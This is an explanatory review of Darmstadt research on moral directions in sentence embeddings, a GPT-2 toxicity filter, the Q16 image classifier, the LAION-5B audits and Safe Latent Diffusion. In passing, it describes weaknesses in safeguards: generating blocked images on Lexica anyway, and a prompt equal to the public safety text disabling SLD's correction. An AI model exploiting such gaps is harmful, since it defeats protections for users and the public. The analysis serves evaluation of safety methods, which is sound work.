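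The researchers tested this themselves with three random sets of 64 verbs from the 1,000 most common English verbs. With these verbs, the first component explained 14.73% of the variance on average. Its correlation with the students' answers was 0.64 for the first set, 0.60 for the second and −0.01 for the third.

These results partly support the group's claim. The first two sets consist mostly of verbs like "draft", "transfer" and "chase", yet their main direction of variation agreed moderately with people's opinions. The third set's main direction showed no such agreement, even though the set contained "kill", "hit" and "suffer". A moral direction therefore doesn't reliably emerge from everyday verbs, and three samples are too few to say how often it does. The researchers also did not report whether a later component in the third set agreed with people's opinions, so it is unclear whether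 the moral direction was absent or only accounted for less of the variation.

They also computed the direction from a different selection of dos and don'ts that shared no verbs with the original. The two directions correlated at 0.92, so the result does not depend on particular words. It may still depend on using words from the two extremes, since both selections did.

The encoder also matters. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, the first component explained 12.11% of the variance and the second 7.86%, and the group found no single clear direction. Selecting opposite kinds of verbs can only bring out a contrast already present in the embeddings, and that contrast is evidently stronger in SBERT's.

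The procedure also applies to other subjects. Libovický (2023), in *Is a Prestigious Job the same as a Prestigious Country?*, used it on 40 European countries, with sentences such as "Being from [country] is considered prestigious". The first component nearly always separated Eastern from Western Europe, and in one model it correlated at 0.79 with national income. Sentences that only said where someone came from gave almost the same result, so the list of countries mattered much more than the mention of prestige. With 30 high-prestige and 30 low-prestige jobs, the first component separated the two groups with 85–93% accuracy.

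The main contrast among the Darmstadt verbs separates "smile", "thank" and "hug" from "murder", "torture" and "rape". The two groups differ in pleasantness as well as morality.

### Moral or merely pleasant

Pleasantness is one of the main ways word meanings differ. According to *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026), research since the 1950s has found that people's ratings of words reduce largely to three dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency and activity. Word embeddings have a similar structure. In *Using Single-Trial Representational Similarity Analysis with EEG to track semantic similarity* (2021), the positions of emotional words along one dimension of an older embedding model matched their pleasantness almost perfectly. Any analysis of nice and nasty verbs is therefore likely to find a scale of pleasantness, whether or not the model also has a moral scale.

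The origin of the verbs makes this more likely. At least 28 of the 48 good and bad verbs come from the 2019 lists of dos and don'ts, which the group had selected by pleasantness. The good ones include "relax", "dream" and "enjoy", although relaxing isn't morally praiseworthy. The check that produced the correlation of 0.92 used verbs from the same source, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations either.

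Some scores from the 2019 version, which used almost the same verbs, seem to reflect pleasantness much more than morality. With the signs reversed so that higher means better, "have fun" had a raw score of 3.8 and "kill time" 2.3, but "be moral" only 0.6. Travelling to the United States scored as good and travelling to Germany as bad. The researchers suspected that historical material in Wikipedia caused this. If so, the score reflected Germany's association with war and genocide rather than any norm about travel.

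Other results are harder to explain by pleasant words alone. "Stealing a friend's girlfriend" had the same score as "stealing", −0.6, even though "friend" and "girlfriend" are pleasant words. In the Moral Choice Machine, adding compliments had raised the score for harming people. SBERT seems to combine the words of a phrase more sensibly, though the group did not report repeating the compliment test on it.

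The human studies can't show whether the direction is specifically moral, because their questions weren't purely moral. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that "should" can refer to a person's desires, to their goals or to rules, and that only the last could make a question ethical. They were mainly criticising Delphi, a system that other researchers had trained on people's moral judgements, but the point applies equally to the "Should I …?" questions used in Darmstadt. Every student approved of having savings, while helping old people scored only 0.8. The students can hardly have thought that saving money was morally better, so they were presumably giving sensible advice. A direction for prudent or generally desirable behaviour would therefore also correlate well with their answers.

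Newer studies have examined the problem with better controls. *Value Entanglement* (2026) built directions in one of OpenAI's embedding models by subtracting the embeddings of phrases such as "morally wrong" from those of phrases such as "morally virtuous". Moral goodness correlated at 0.58 with grammatical correctness, but only at −0.06 with economic value and 0.04 with physical movement, a control property. A direction built from moral words can therefore also reflect some other kinds of "good", though not all of them.

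The most careful test so far, Liga, Yu and Magnini's *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), examined the internal components of 14 more recent language models. The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differed in only a few words. Some pairs concerned morality, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and others concerned prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. Five annotators, who didn't know the intended categories, confirmed which pairs were moral. The researchers then took the outputs that individual components produced for one phrase in a pair, substituted them while the model processed the other phrase, and measured how much the model's verdict changed.

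The components that controlled moral verdicts also controlled the other verdicts. Their share of the total effect was the same for moral and non-moral norms when the prompt contained the word "morally" (a ratio of 1.00), and nearly the same when it didn't (0.90). Without that word, the share was just as large for phrases about good or bad things happening to a person, which involved no conduct to judge. The models could still distinguish the categories, favouring the annotators' answer in 81–92% of cases when prompted to say which category a phrase belonged to.

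These models differ from BERT in design and size, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it makes a purely moral direction in BERT less plausible. The direction the Darmstadt group found probably represents general approval. The researchers chose so many harmful verbs that harm to other people dominates the negative end, which is why the direction agrees with moral opinion as often as it does.

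### A filter for GPT-2

The group used the moral direction to make GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, produce less offensive text. GPT-2 writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The usual procedure keeps only the most probable tokens and picks one at random.

MoralDirection filters the remaining candidates a second time. It attaches each one to the text so far, computes the moral score of the whole passage with SBERT and removes the candidate if the score is below a threshold. The researchers tried three thresholds: −0.5, meant to exclude only extreme topics such as murder; 0, meant to exclude everything negative, including lies; and 0.5, meant to favour positive text.

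The filter keeps at least five candidate tokens so that GPT-2 always has a choice. Suppose eight candidates remain and the threshold is 0. If six score above zero, the filter keeps those six. If only two do, it keeps the five with the highest scores, including three below the threshold. This is likely to happen when the user's prompt is already abusive, because the prompt counts towards the score of the passage. Even the highest-scoring continuations may then be bad.

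In TU Darmstadt's *Tactful machines*, Schramowski presented the filter's independence from the underlying model as an advantage: "We don't need access to the parameters of the model". The filter does need the list of candidate tokens and some control over which one the model picks. According to the paper, GPT-3's public interface did not allow this at the time. The method is also slow, because SBERT has to score every candidate at every step. With 50 candidates per step, a 20-token continuation requires 1,000 evaluations.

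The researchers tested the filter on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence beginnings, some toxic and some harmless. GPT-2 completed each one ten times. Perspective, a commercial tool for moderating online comments, then rated the toxicity of every completion from 0 to 1. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The researchers counted completions rated 0.5 or higher as toxic.

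The paper compares the filter with two established methods. Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) trains GPT-2 further on non-toxic text. Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM) use a toxicity classifier to adjust GPT-2's activations during text generation. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one completion was toxic.

| System | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, original settings | 0.87 | 0.47 |
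| GPT-2, wider sampling | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| DAPT | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| PPLM | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| MoralDirection, threshold −0.5 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| MoralDirection, threshold 0 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| MoralDirection, threshold 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

The second row is the fair baseline for the filter. The researchers let GPT-2 sample from a longer list of tokens than in the original tests, so that the filter had enough candidates to choose from. This change alone lowered the figure for toxic prompts from 0.87 to 0.71. The filter with threshold 0 then lowered it to 0.31. The moral direction therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the fall from 0.87 to 0.31.

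The filter's lead over the other methods is smaller than it looks in the table, because their results come from the original tests, where the baseline was 0.87. PPLM lowered the figure by 0.38 from that baseline, while the filter lowered it by 0.40 from its own. The filter's relative reduction was larger, at 56% compared with 44% for PPLM and 33% for DAPT. The PPLM figures also come from only 10,000 of the prompts. A proper comparison would have run all the methods with the same sampling settings.

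These figures measure the worst of several completions, so they are higher than the share of completions that were toxic. If 31% of prompts produced exactly one toxic completion out of ten, only about 3% of all completions would be toxic. GPT-2 produced very toxic text, rated above 0.9, at least once for 9.82% of the prompts, compared with 2.63% for PPLM, 2.62% for DAPT and 1.17% for the filter with threshold 0.

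When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, the wider sampling instead raised the chance of toxic text from 0.31 to 0.43. The filter lowered it to 0.07 with a threshold of 0, slightly worse than PPLM's 0.05, and to 0.00 with a threshold of 0.5.

The main gap in this evidence is that neither the paper nor its supplement measures the fluency of the filtered text. The researchers could have calculated the text's probability under another language model or asked people to rate it, but they only printed examples. A low toxicity rating means little unless the text still makes sense and fits the prompt, since a program that answered every prompt with a weather report would also have a toxicity of nearly zero. The filter removes some of GPT-2's most probable tokens, and the wider sampling admits less probable ones, so some loss of quality seems likely. One filtered completion reads "smiling and smiling back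 at me in this little chatty little". But GPT-2 also wrote nonsense without the filter, and the researchers picked the examples for their toxicity, so the examples don't show the average quality.

The examples show more clearly what the filter removes. One prompt begins with a man grabbing a woman. Without the filter, GPT-2 continued with crude descriptions of sexual assault. With the threshold at 0.5, the strictest setting, it described him holding her by the waist and kissing her. The wording was now affectionate, but the man was still grabbing her. Perspective rated this completion at 0.42, below the limit for toxic text. The rule about keeping five candidates may have let it through, but a filter for pleasantness would be expected to fail this way. Another prompt, about men shouting abuse, led to a racial slur even at the strictest setting.

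The experiment shows that a list of verbs and an existing encoder can reduce toxic output considerably, without any examples of toxic text. This was useful in 2021, when the alternatives required retraining the language model or training a classifier for it. The group didn't test a filter based on ordinary sentiment scores, so the experiment can't show that a moral direction works better than a pleasantness direction.

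The researchers wrote that the scores reflect norms in texts by an unknown group of people, probably mostly English speakers, and that nobody should use them as advice. They said they were not trying to teach machines right and wrong or to show that language models understand morality. They also noted that the moral direction inherits social biases from BERT, with slightly different scores for marrying a girlfriend and marrying a boyfriend, and that Perspective may be biased too.

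The filter nevertheless turns these descriptive scores into rules about what GPT-2 may write, a step that matters for alignment in general. Its threshold of 0 excludes anything BERT scores as negative, which includes eating meat, according to the paper's figures.

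## 2021–2023: auditing image datasets for inappropriate content

After using the GPT-2 filter to correct a model's text output, the lab turned to image training data with a system called Q16. The name refers to question 16 of a questionnaire for dataset publishers, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). Question 16 asks whether the dataset contains anything that, when viewed directly, "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety".

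Nobody can check millions of images for inappropriate content by looking at them all. Karan Desai and colleagues acknowledged this in *RedCaps* (2021), which introduced a dataset of 12 million captioned pictures from Reddit. They had picked forums that seemed harmless, dropped captions containing any of 400 suspicious words or phrases, and run an existing detector for explicit images. They also checked 50,000 pictures by hand and found one with nudity. In *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022), Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting proposed having a model pick out suspicious images for people to check.

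### Two learned vectors

Q16 relies on CLIP, which OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and text into vectors in the same space. OpenAI trained the two encoders together on 400 million pictures and their captions from the internet. Four pictures and their captions, for example, form 16 possible pairs. Training raises the cosine similarity of the four correct pairs and lowers that of the other 12, so a photo of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" end up close together.

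The researchers first sorted images by comparing each one with two sentences of the form "This image is about something …", ending in opposite words. They tried "moral" and "immoral", "praiseworthy" and "blameworthy", and "good behavior" and "bad behavior", but "positive" and "negative" worked best. The contrast the model draws may be closer to pleasantness than to morality, as with the moral direction in BERT.

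They then replaced the two sentences with two vectors learned from examples. If both vectors and the image embedding have length 1, the rule is

score = image · "inappropriate" vector − image · "acceptable" vector

and Q16 flags the image if the score is above zero. In two dimensions, the vectors might be (0, 1) and (1, 0). An image at (0.6, 0.8) then scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and Q16 flags it. Training starts from the embeddings of the two written sentences and adjusts them until as many examples as possible fall on the correct side. CLIP itself stays frozen. In the version that did best, each vector has 512 numbers, so training changes 1,024 numbers and leaves CLIP's roughly 150 million untouched.

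Q16 uses the same subtraction as the Moral Choice Machine, with an image in place of the question. It also replaces the "yes" and "no" answers of 2019, which were ordinary sentences, with two vectors determined by people's moral ratings.

Those ratings come from *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)* (Crone, Bode and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 2,941 photographs for psychologists. Participants rated what each photo portrays from 1 (immoral or blameworthy) to 5 (moral or praiseworthy). The Darmstadt group treated the 962 photos with an average rating below 2.5 as inappropriate and the 712 above 3.5 as acceptable.

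This question differs somewhat from question 16. A news photo of a massacre is distressing and shows something immoral, but a photo of surgery may be distressing without showing anything immoral.

### How much CLIP already knew

The best version of Q16 classified 96.3% of the photos correctly. The researchers repeatedly trained it on nine tenths of the photos and tested it on the rest. They compared it with ResNet50, an older type of image network. ResNet50 had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures labelled by the object they show.

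| Model | What the researchers trained on the moral ratings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | One final layer | 78.4% |
| ResNet50, larger ImageNet | The whole network | 85.0% |
| ResNet50, CLIP | Two vectors | 90.6% |
| Vision transformer, CLIP | Two vectors | 96.3% |

The second and third rows make the most informative comparison because they use the same type of network. CLIP's version did better even though the researchers adjusted far less of it. The vision transformer, a newer type of network, passed 90% with only 60 labelled photos. Using the two written sentences and no labelled photos worked about as well as training the final layer of ImageNet networks.

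CLIP had therefore already learned most of the contrast from captions, as the group's general claim predicts. But always answering "inappropriate" would have been right 57% of the time, and a network trained only to name objects reached 78%. Much of the task evidently consists of recognising things like guns and wounds.

The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers left out the 1,267 photos with middling ratings, 43% of the collection. They did not check whether Q16 measures more than pleasantness. Crone and colleagues had collected separate ratings of how pleasant each photo was, so the researchers could have tested Q16 on photos where the two ratings disagree.

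### The audit of ImageNet and OpenImages

For the audit, the group relearned the vectors, this time counting only photos rated below 1.5 as inappropriate. They called the result conservative but reliable and gave no accuracy for it. Q16 flagged 40,501 of 1,331,167 images in ImageNet (3.0%) and 43,395 of 1,743,042 in the newer OpenImages (2.5%).

To summarise so many images, the group had another model, MAGMA, write ten captions for each and turned the captions into word clouds. One cloud gave each word the weight

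weight = (observed − expected)² / expected

where the expected count comes from the images that Q16 did not flag. A word that appears 50 times instead of an expected 10 gets a weight of 1,600 / 10 = 160. Words such as "blood", "torture" and "execution" stood out in ImageNet. The researchers did not evaluate the captions, and they warned that the clouds favour frequent content over rare but severe content.

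The group's finds in ImageNet included images of swastikas, people in Ku Klux Klan robes, a person murdered with a screwdriver and a harmed woman in an abaya. An earlier search by hand had missed the image of the woman. In OpenImages the group found a picture of American soldiers posing with dead bodies at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Its labels were "person", "man", "clothing" and "human face". Human annotators had drawn boxes around the objects in the picture but had not removed it.

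Many other flags were wrong or at least debatable. The ImageNet categories flagged most often were gas masks (797 images), guillotines (783) and revolvers (725), which an object-recognition program may well need in its training data. Q16 also flagged 554 images of ticks and 397 of spiders, which many people find unpleasant but which are hardly immoral. In OpenImages, some of the apparent wounds it flagged were zombie make-up, though others were real.

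The researchers didn't report what share of the flags was correct, and that share can be low even when a classifier is highly accurate on balanced test photos. Suppose 10,000 of a million images are inappropriate and a classifier is right 96.3% of the time on both kinds. It would find 9,630 of the 10,000 but also flag 36,630 of the 990,000 harmless ones, so about four in five flags would be wrong. The group therefore advised against deleting images just because they were flagged. It also didn't check a sample of the unflagged images, so the audit can't show how many inappropriate images Q16 missed.

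### LAION-5B: labels instead of deletion

Q16 was soon applied on a much larger scale, to LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion pairs of image links and captions that was then the largest open collection of its kind. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) started from about 50 billion images in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used CLIP to compare each image with the description on its page. They dropped English pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, which removed around 90% of the pairs.

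They used two classifiers to label what remained. They had trained one themselves to detect pornographic and sexualised images, and it flagged 3%, or roughly 175 million. They used the other, Q16, to detect other inappropriate content, such as violence and degradation. The images it flagged had captions about weapons, murder, slavery and racism, but also about Halloween costumes, films and comics. Both classifiers build on CLIP, which had also been used to select the data, so the selection and both classifiers could all miss content that CLIP represents badly.

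LAION's team tried to filter out illegal content, but otherwise labelled images instead of removing them. They argued that automatic filters let harmful images through and discard harmless ones, that cultures disagree about what is offensive, and that users should decide according to their task. Researchers who study harmful data or develop better filters also need examples. Labelling fits the purpose of question 16, which is to describe a dataset, but leaves the cleaning to whoever trains a model.

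The team was inconsistent about how far users could trust the labels. In the main text they recommended LAION-5B for academic research only and warned against relying on the labels to make it safe for products. In an appendix they wrote that filtering with the labels removed almost all unsafe results, so they were confident that a generator trained on the data would not produce unexpectedly unsafe images. By then, Stable Diffusion's developers had trained it on parts of LAION-5B. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, was one of the dataset's two sponsors.

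### The discovery of child abuse material

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) that LAION-5B contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that experts had until then assumed that image generators produced such material only by combining adult pornography with harmless photos of children.

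LAION withdrew the dataset and said in a statement that it distributed only links and had developed "rigorous filters" (LAION, 2023). Thiel told Fortune that the dataset seemed to be the work of AI enthusiasts with little experience of safety measures.

The main failure was in removal, since even a correctly labelled image would have stayed in the dataset. Neither classifier could also separate illegal images from other pornography or violence. The suspected instances were rare, about one in 1.8 million images. A detector that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless images would have produced nearly six million false alarms.

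Child protection organisations use hashes, short codes computed from known illegal images, which let a program find copies without anyone having to look at them. This method finds only material that someone has already catalogued. On August 30, 2024, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B, after working with the Stanford group, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that LAION compared its data with more than 16 million hashes of images and web addresses and removed 2,236 links, leaving about 5.5 billion image-text pairs.

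Cleaning the dataset also doesn't change models already trained on it. In ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised LAION's improvements but called for "tainted models" to be withdrawn. The company Runway had just taken down an older version of Stable Diffusion that the Stanford group considered the most popular model for generating explicit images.

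### Whose judgement the ratings carry

Q16's standard for inappropriate content comes partly from the captions CLIP was trained on and partly from a fairly narrow group of people who chose and rated photos. Crone and colleagues paid 476 online workers, about 90% of them in the United States and the rest in India, to find photos for concepts such as "theft" or "generosity". The raters were 1,812 American online workers and 904 Melbourne psychology students with an average age of 19. Every photo had ratings from American liberals, conservatives and moderates, so the sample was more balanced politically than culturally.

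Individual raters agreed only moderately about morality, although averages over about 35 people were stable. Q16 uses only the averages, which don't show how much the raters disagreed. If half the raters give a photo a 1 and the other half a 5, its average is 3, and the Darmstadt group's selection leaves it out. Q16 was therefore never trained on the photos that divided people most. Schramowski and colleagues recognised the problem and suggested modelling the raters separately.

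The choice of photos adds a further bias. Crone and colleagues found that cruelty and degradation are easier to photograph than betrayal or unfairness, since viewers can recognize a punch in a picture without explanation, but not adultery. They also excluded cartoons and images with prominent text, but people use Q16 on comics, memes and artificial images.

### Independent measurements of the error rate

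Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed outside test of Q16 in *UnsafeBench*. They searched LAION-5B and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures, for 11 kinds of unsafe content and labelled about 10,000 of the results by hand. The table gives Q16's F1 score for the nine kinds they considered it able to detect. F1 combines the share of unsafe images that a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

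| Content | Web images | AI-generated images | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocking | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Deception | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Violence | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Illegal activity | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Hate | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Health | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Self-harm | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Political | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Harassment | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

These scores are far below the 0.97 that the Darmstadt group reported on its own test photos. For hateful images, Q16 missed 30.6% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the safe ones. These error rates and the F1 score imply that only about 43% of its flags were correct. Q16 still had the best F1 score for hate of all the classifiers tested, including OpenAI's much larger GPT-4V.

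Part of the gap exists because the task was different and harder. Qu and colleagues found their images by searching for unsafe content, so even the safe ones tended to be borderline, and the labels followed OpenAI's content policy instead of moral ratings. The three people who labelled the images agreed only moderately (0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). No classifier could match such labels perfectly, but Q16's error rate outside its own test photos is clearly much higher than 4%.

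Q16 became a standard measure of how safe image generators are, and the lab used it in its own tests of Safe Latent Diffusion. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) combines it with NudeNet, a nudity detector, and counts an image as inappropriate if either one flags it. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) warns that Q16 misclassifies images relatively often and advises readers to look at overall trends rather than small differences.

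Newer image judges have overtaken Q16, but researchers still use it. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) lists it as a "legacy" detector and flags images that score above 0.7. *Safety Alignment Backfires* used 0.5, so the percentages in the two papers are not comparable. The 2026 paper also points out that a safety method can get a low flag rate by ruining the images.

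## 2022–2023: Safe Latent Diffusion

Stable Diffusion's developers trained its first versions on the English part of LAION-5B, about 2.3 billion image-text pairs, without excluding the images that LAION had labelled as suspicious. In late 2022 the Darmstadt group measured how often the resulting model produces inappropriate pictures. The group also proposed a method, *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023), that steers the model away from a written list of unwanted concepts during generation, without retraining it.

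### Country names and nudity

The researchers began with deliberately ambiguous prompts that paired a country's adjective with "body", such as "japanese body" or "nigerian body". An ordinary image search for these phrases might return comparisons of average body shapes or pictures of flags. The researchers generated 100 images for each of 50 countries with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used NudeNet to count those with exposed genitalia. Japan had the highest share, at over 75%, compared with an average of 35%. Prompts about European, Asian and Oceanian countries produced far more nudity than those about countries in Africa or the Americas.

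The training data show a similar pattern. For each phrase, the group retrieved the 100 images in the English dataset that were closest to it in CLIP's embedding space. For "japanese body", 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries. Indonesia, Thailand and India were also among the top five. Schramowski and colleagues attribute this to the sexualised portrayal of Asian women on the English-language internet. The training images may not be the only cause, because Stable Diffusion also takes its text embeddings from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on other data.

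Stable Diffusion already came with a safety checker, a classifier that examines each finished image and replaces suspicious ones with a black square. But operators can switch it off. The group tested Lexica, which had just added its own image generator, with prompts known to trigger the checker, and got the pictures anyway. When the checker does work, a user whose image is blocked gets nothing, even if the prompt was innocent. The researchers wanted the model to produce an acceptable picture instead.

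### The safety term

To the two noise estimates of classifier-free guidance, Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third, for a text that names what the picture should not show. The default text lists 20 terms, including "hate", "nudity", "blood", "weapons" and "drug use", which the group modelled on the content policies of commercial image generators. The program then computes

guided estimate = no-prompt estimate + guidance scale × (prompt estimate − no-prompt estimate − safety term)

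safety term = weight × (concept estimate − no-prompt estimate)

With a weight of 0, this is ordinary guidance. With a weight of 1, the program subtracts the whole contribution of the unwanted concepts. It chooses the weight separately for each of the thousands of numbers that make up the compressed picture, because the researchers wanted to change only those parts that the prompt was pushing towards the concepts. If d is the prompt estimate minus the concept estimate, the rule is

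weight = min(1, safety scale × |d|) if d < λ

weight = 0 if d ≥ λ

where λ is a threshold that the developer sets.

The published paper prints max(1, |φ|), where φ is the safety scale times d, but this must be a mistake for min(1, |φ|). The paper's text describes the weight as clipped, so that a very large safety scale only brings more of the weights up to 1, whereas a maximum would let them exceed 1. MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a port of the released program to another software framework, also caps the weight at 1.

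Two numbers from a picture show how the rule works. Let the guidance scale be 7.5, λ 0.01 and the safety scale 1,000. Suppose the no-prompt estimate is 0.10, the prompt estimate 0.30 and the concept estimate 0.305. Ordinary guidance would give 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.20 = 1.60. Here d is −0.005, which is below the threshold, and 1,000 × 0.005 = 5, so the program caps the weight at 1. The safety term is then 0.305 − 0.10 = 0.205, and the result is

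0.10 + 7.5 × (0.20 − 0.205) = 0.0625

The prompt's effect has almost disappeared. The printed formula would give a weight of 5 and a result of about −6.1, far outside the normal range.

If the prompt estimate for another number is 0.50 and the other two estimates are the same as before, d is 0.195. This is above the threshold, so the weight is 0 and the result stays at 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.40 = 3.10.

The threshold test uses the sign of d, not its size, so it serves its purpose only crudely. If all three estimates in the second example had the opposite sign (−0.10, −0.50 and −0.305), d would be −0.195. The program would apply the full safety term and change the result from −3.10 to about −1.56, even though the prompt and the concept would be exactly as far apart as before. The sign of an individual number has no moral meaning, so the rule also alters many parts of a picture where the prompt and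 the unwanted concepts differ considerably.

The formula also turns the protection off when a user's prompt is identical to the safety text, even though such a prompt explicitly names unsafe content. In that case d is 0 everywhere, and so is the weight. This hardly matters in practice, because at a safety scale of 1,000 a difference of 0.001 is enough for full weight. But the default text is public, so a careful operator should block it as a prompt.

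The paper overstates the model's contribution when it says the method relies on the model's understanding of "right" and "wrong". In the Moral Choice Machine and MoralDirection, the researchers tried to extract moral evaluations from the model. Here they supply the evaluation by writing the list of concepts to suppress, and the model contributes only its knowledge of what violence or nudity looks like. If the safety text were "flowers", the same formula would suppress flowers. This is convenient for developers because anyone can change the policy by editing a sentence, but the method gives no evidence that an image generator has absorbed moral norms.

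### Warm-up, momentum and the four settings

Two additions control when the safety term acts and how strongly. One is a warm-up period at the start, when the program computes the safety term but doesn't apply it. A short warm-up lets the program change what the picture is about, so a longer one preserves more of the original composition.

Momentum strengthens the push wherever it keeps pointing in the same direction. At each step, the program adds a fraction of a running average of earlier safety terms to the current one:

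new safety term = weight × (concept estimate − no-prompt estimate) + momentum scale × running average

new running average = β × old average + (1 − β) × new safety term

With a momentum scale of 0.5 and a β of 0.7, a push that would otherwise stay constant grows to 1.8 times its original size after ten steps and eventually approaches double. The average also builds up during the warm-up, so after a seven-step warm-up, the first push the program applies is already about 1.7 times as strong as it would be without momentum.

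The group combined these parameters into four settings.

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale | Threshold λ | Momentum scale | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The Weak setting removes superficial splashes of blood but not serious injuries, and it may not remove nudity from an oil painting. Medium might put a nude figure in a bikini, and the two stronger settings might put it in something closer to a dress. Schramowski and colleagues offered several settings because a professional artist and a four-year-old need different levels of protection. The released program uses the Medium values by default, according to Hugging Face's documentation, *Safe Stable Diffusion*.

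Max is a different kind of intervention from the other three. The group recommended a threshold between 0 and 0.03, a safety scale between 100 and 3,000 and at least five warm-up steps, and Max is outside all three ranges. With a threshold of 1, nearly every number in the picture passes the test, and nearly every weight is 1. Leaving out momentum, the formula then shrinks to

no-prompt estimate + guidance scale × (prompt estimate − concept estimate)

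This is almost the same as a negative prompt, a simpler technique that many users of image generators already knew. A negative prompt replaces the no-prompt estimate with the concept estimate throughout, which gives

concept estimate + guidance scale × (prompt estimate − concept estimate)

The two formulas differ only in their first term. The researchers noticed that Max often changes pictures much as a negative prompt does. They objected to negative prompts mainly because these always alter the picture heavily, whereas the weaker settings of Safe Latent Diffusion can make small corrections. They also wanted to leave the negative prompt free for users. Safe Latent Diffusion needs a third noise estimate at each step, which means 50% more network evaluations.

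### Building a test set from real prompts

To test the method on more than nudity, the group needed prompts that lead to many kinds of inappropriate images. It first tried RealToxicityPrompts, the sentence beginnings from the GPT-2 experiment. But most of them don't describe anything visible, and Stable Diffusion often turned them into pictures of random letters. So the researchers collected prompts that people had used to make images, and called the collection Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P).

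They chose seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. By their count, they covered these with 26 search terms, such as "bullying", "eating disorder" and "theft". In September and October 2022 they entered each term on Lexica and saved the prompts behind the first 250 images. This would have given up to 6,500 prompts, of which 4,703 remained after they removed duplicates.

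Lexica used CLIP to match search terms with the images rather than with the wording of the prompts. A prompt could therefore enter the collection because its image looked like "suffering", even if its text had nothing to do with suffering. One prompt was for the four horsewomen of the apocalypse in the style of several artists, and 80% of the images that Stable Diffusion generated from it were inappropriate, compared with 20% for "veins on an arm forming a rose".

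This explains why a filter for offensive language fails on I2P. Perspective, the comment-moderation tool from the GPT-2 experiment, rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic. A prompt's toxicity correlated weakly (0.22) with the share of inappropriate images it produced.

The researchers concluded that suppressing "bad" words in prompts isn't a reliable protection. Their figures don't fully establish this, because Perspective detects abusive language, and a request for a wounded man in a bath full of blood isn't abusive. A filter for words like "blood" and "wounded" would catch more prompts than Perspective did. The researchers saw no clear link between frequent words and inappropriate images, but they did not report testing such a filter. The country prompts are better evidence for their conclusion, since "japanese body" contains no word that a reasonable filter could block.

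The group chose the I2P prompts because people had already made suspicious-looking images with them, mostly using Stable Diffusion itself. This makes I2P useful for comparing safeguards on difficult prompts, but results on it don't measure how often an ordinary user gets inappropriate images.

### Results on I2P

The researchers generated ten images per prompt with each method, or about 47,000 images for each column of the table below. They counted an image as inappropriate if Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. They used one list of 20 terms as the safety text in every category and as the negative prompt.

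| Category | No protection | Negative prompt | Weak | Medium | Strong | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Harassment | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Violence | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Self-harm | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Sexual content | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Shocking images | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
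| Illegal activity | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| All prompts | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

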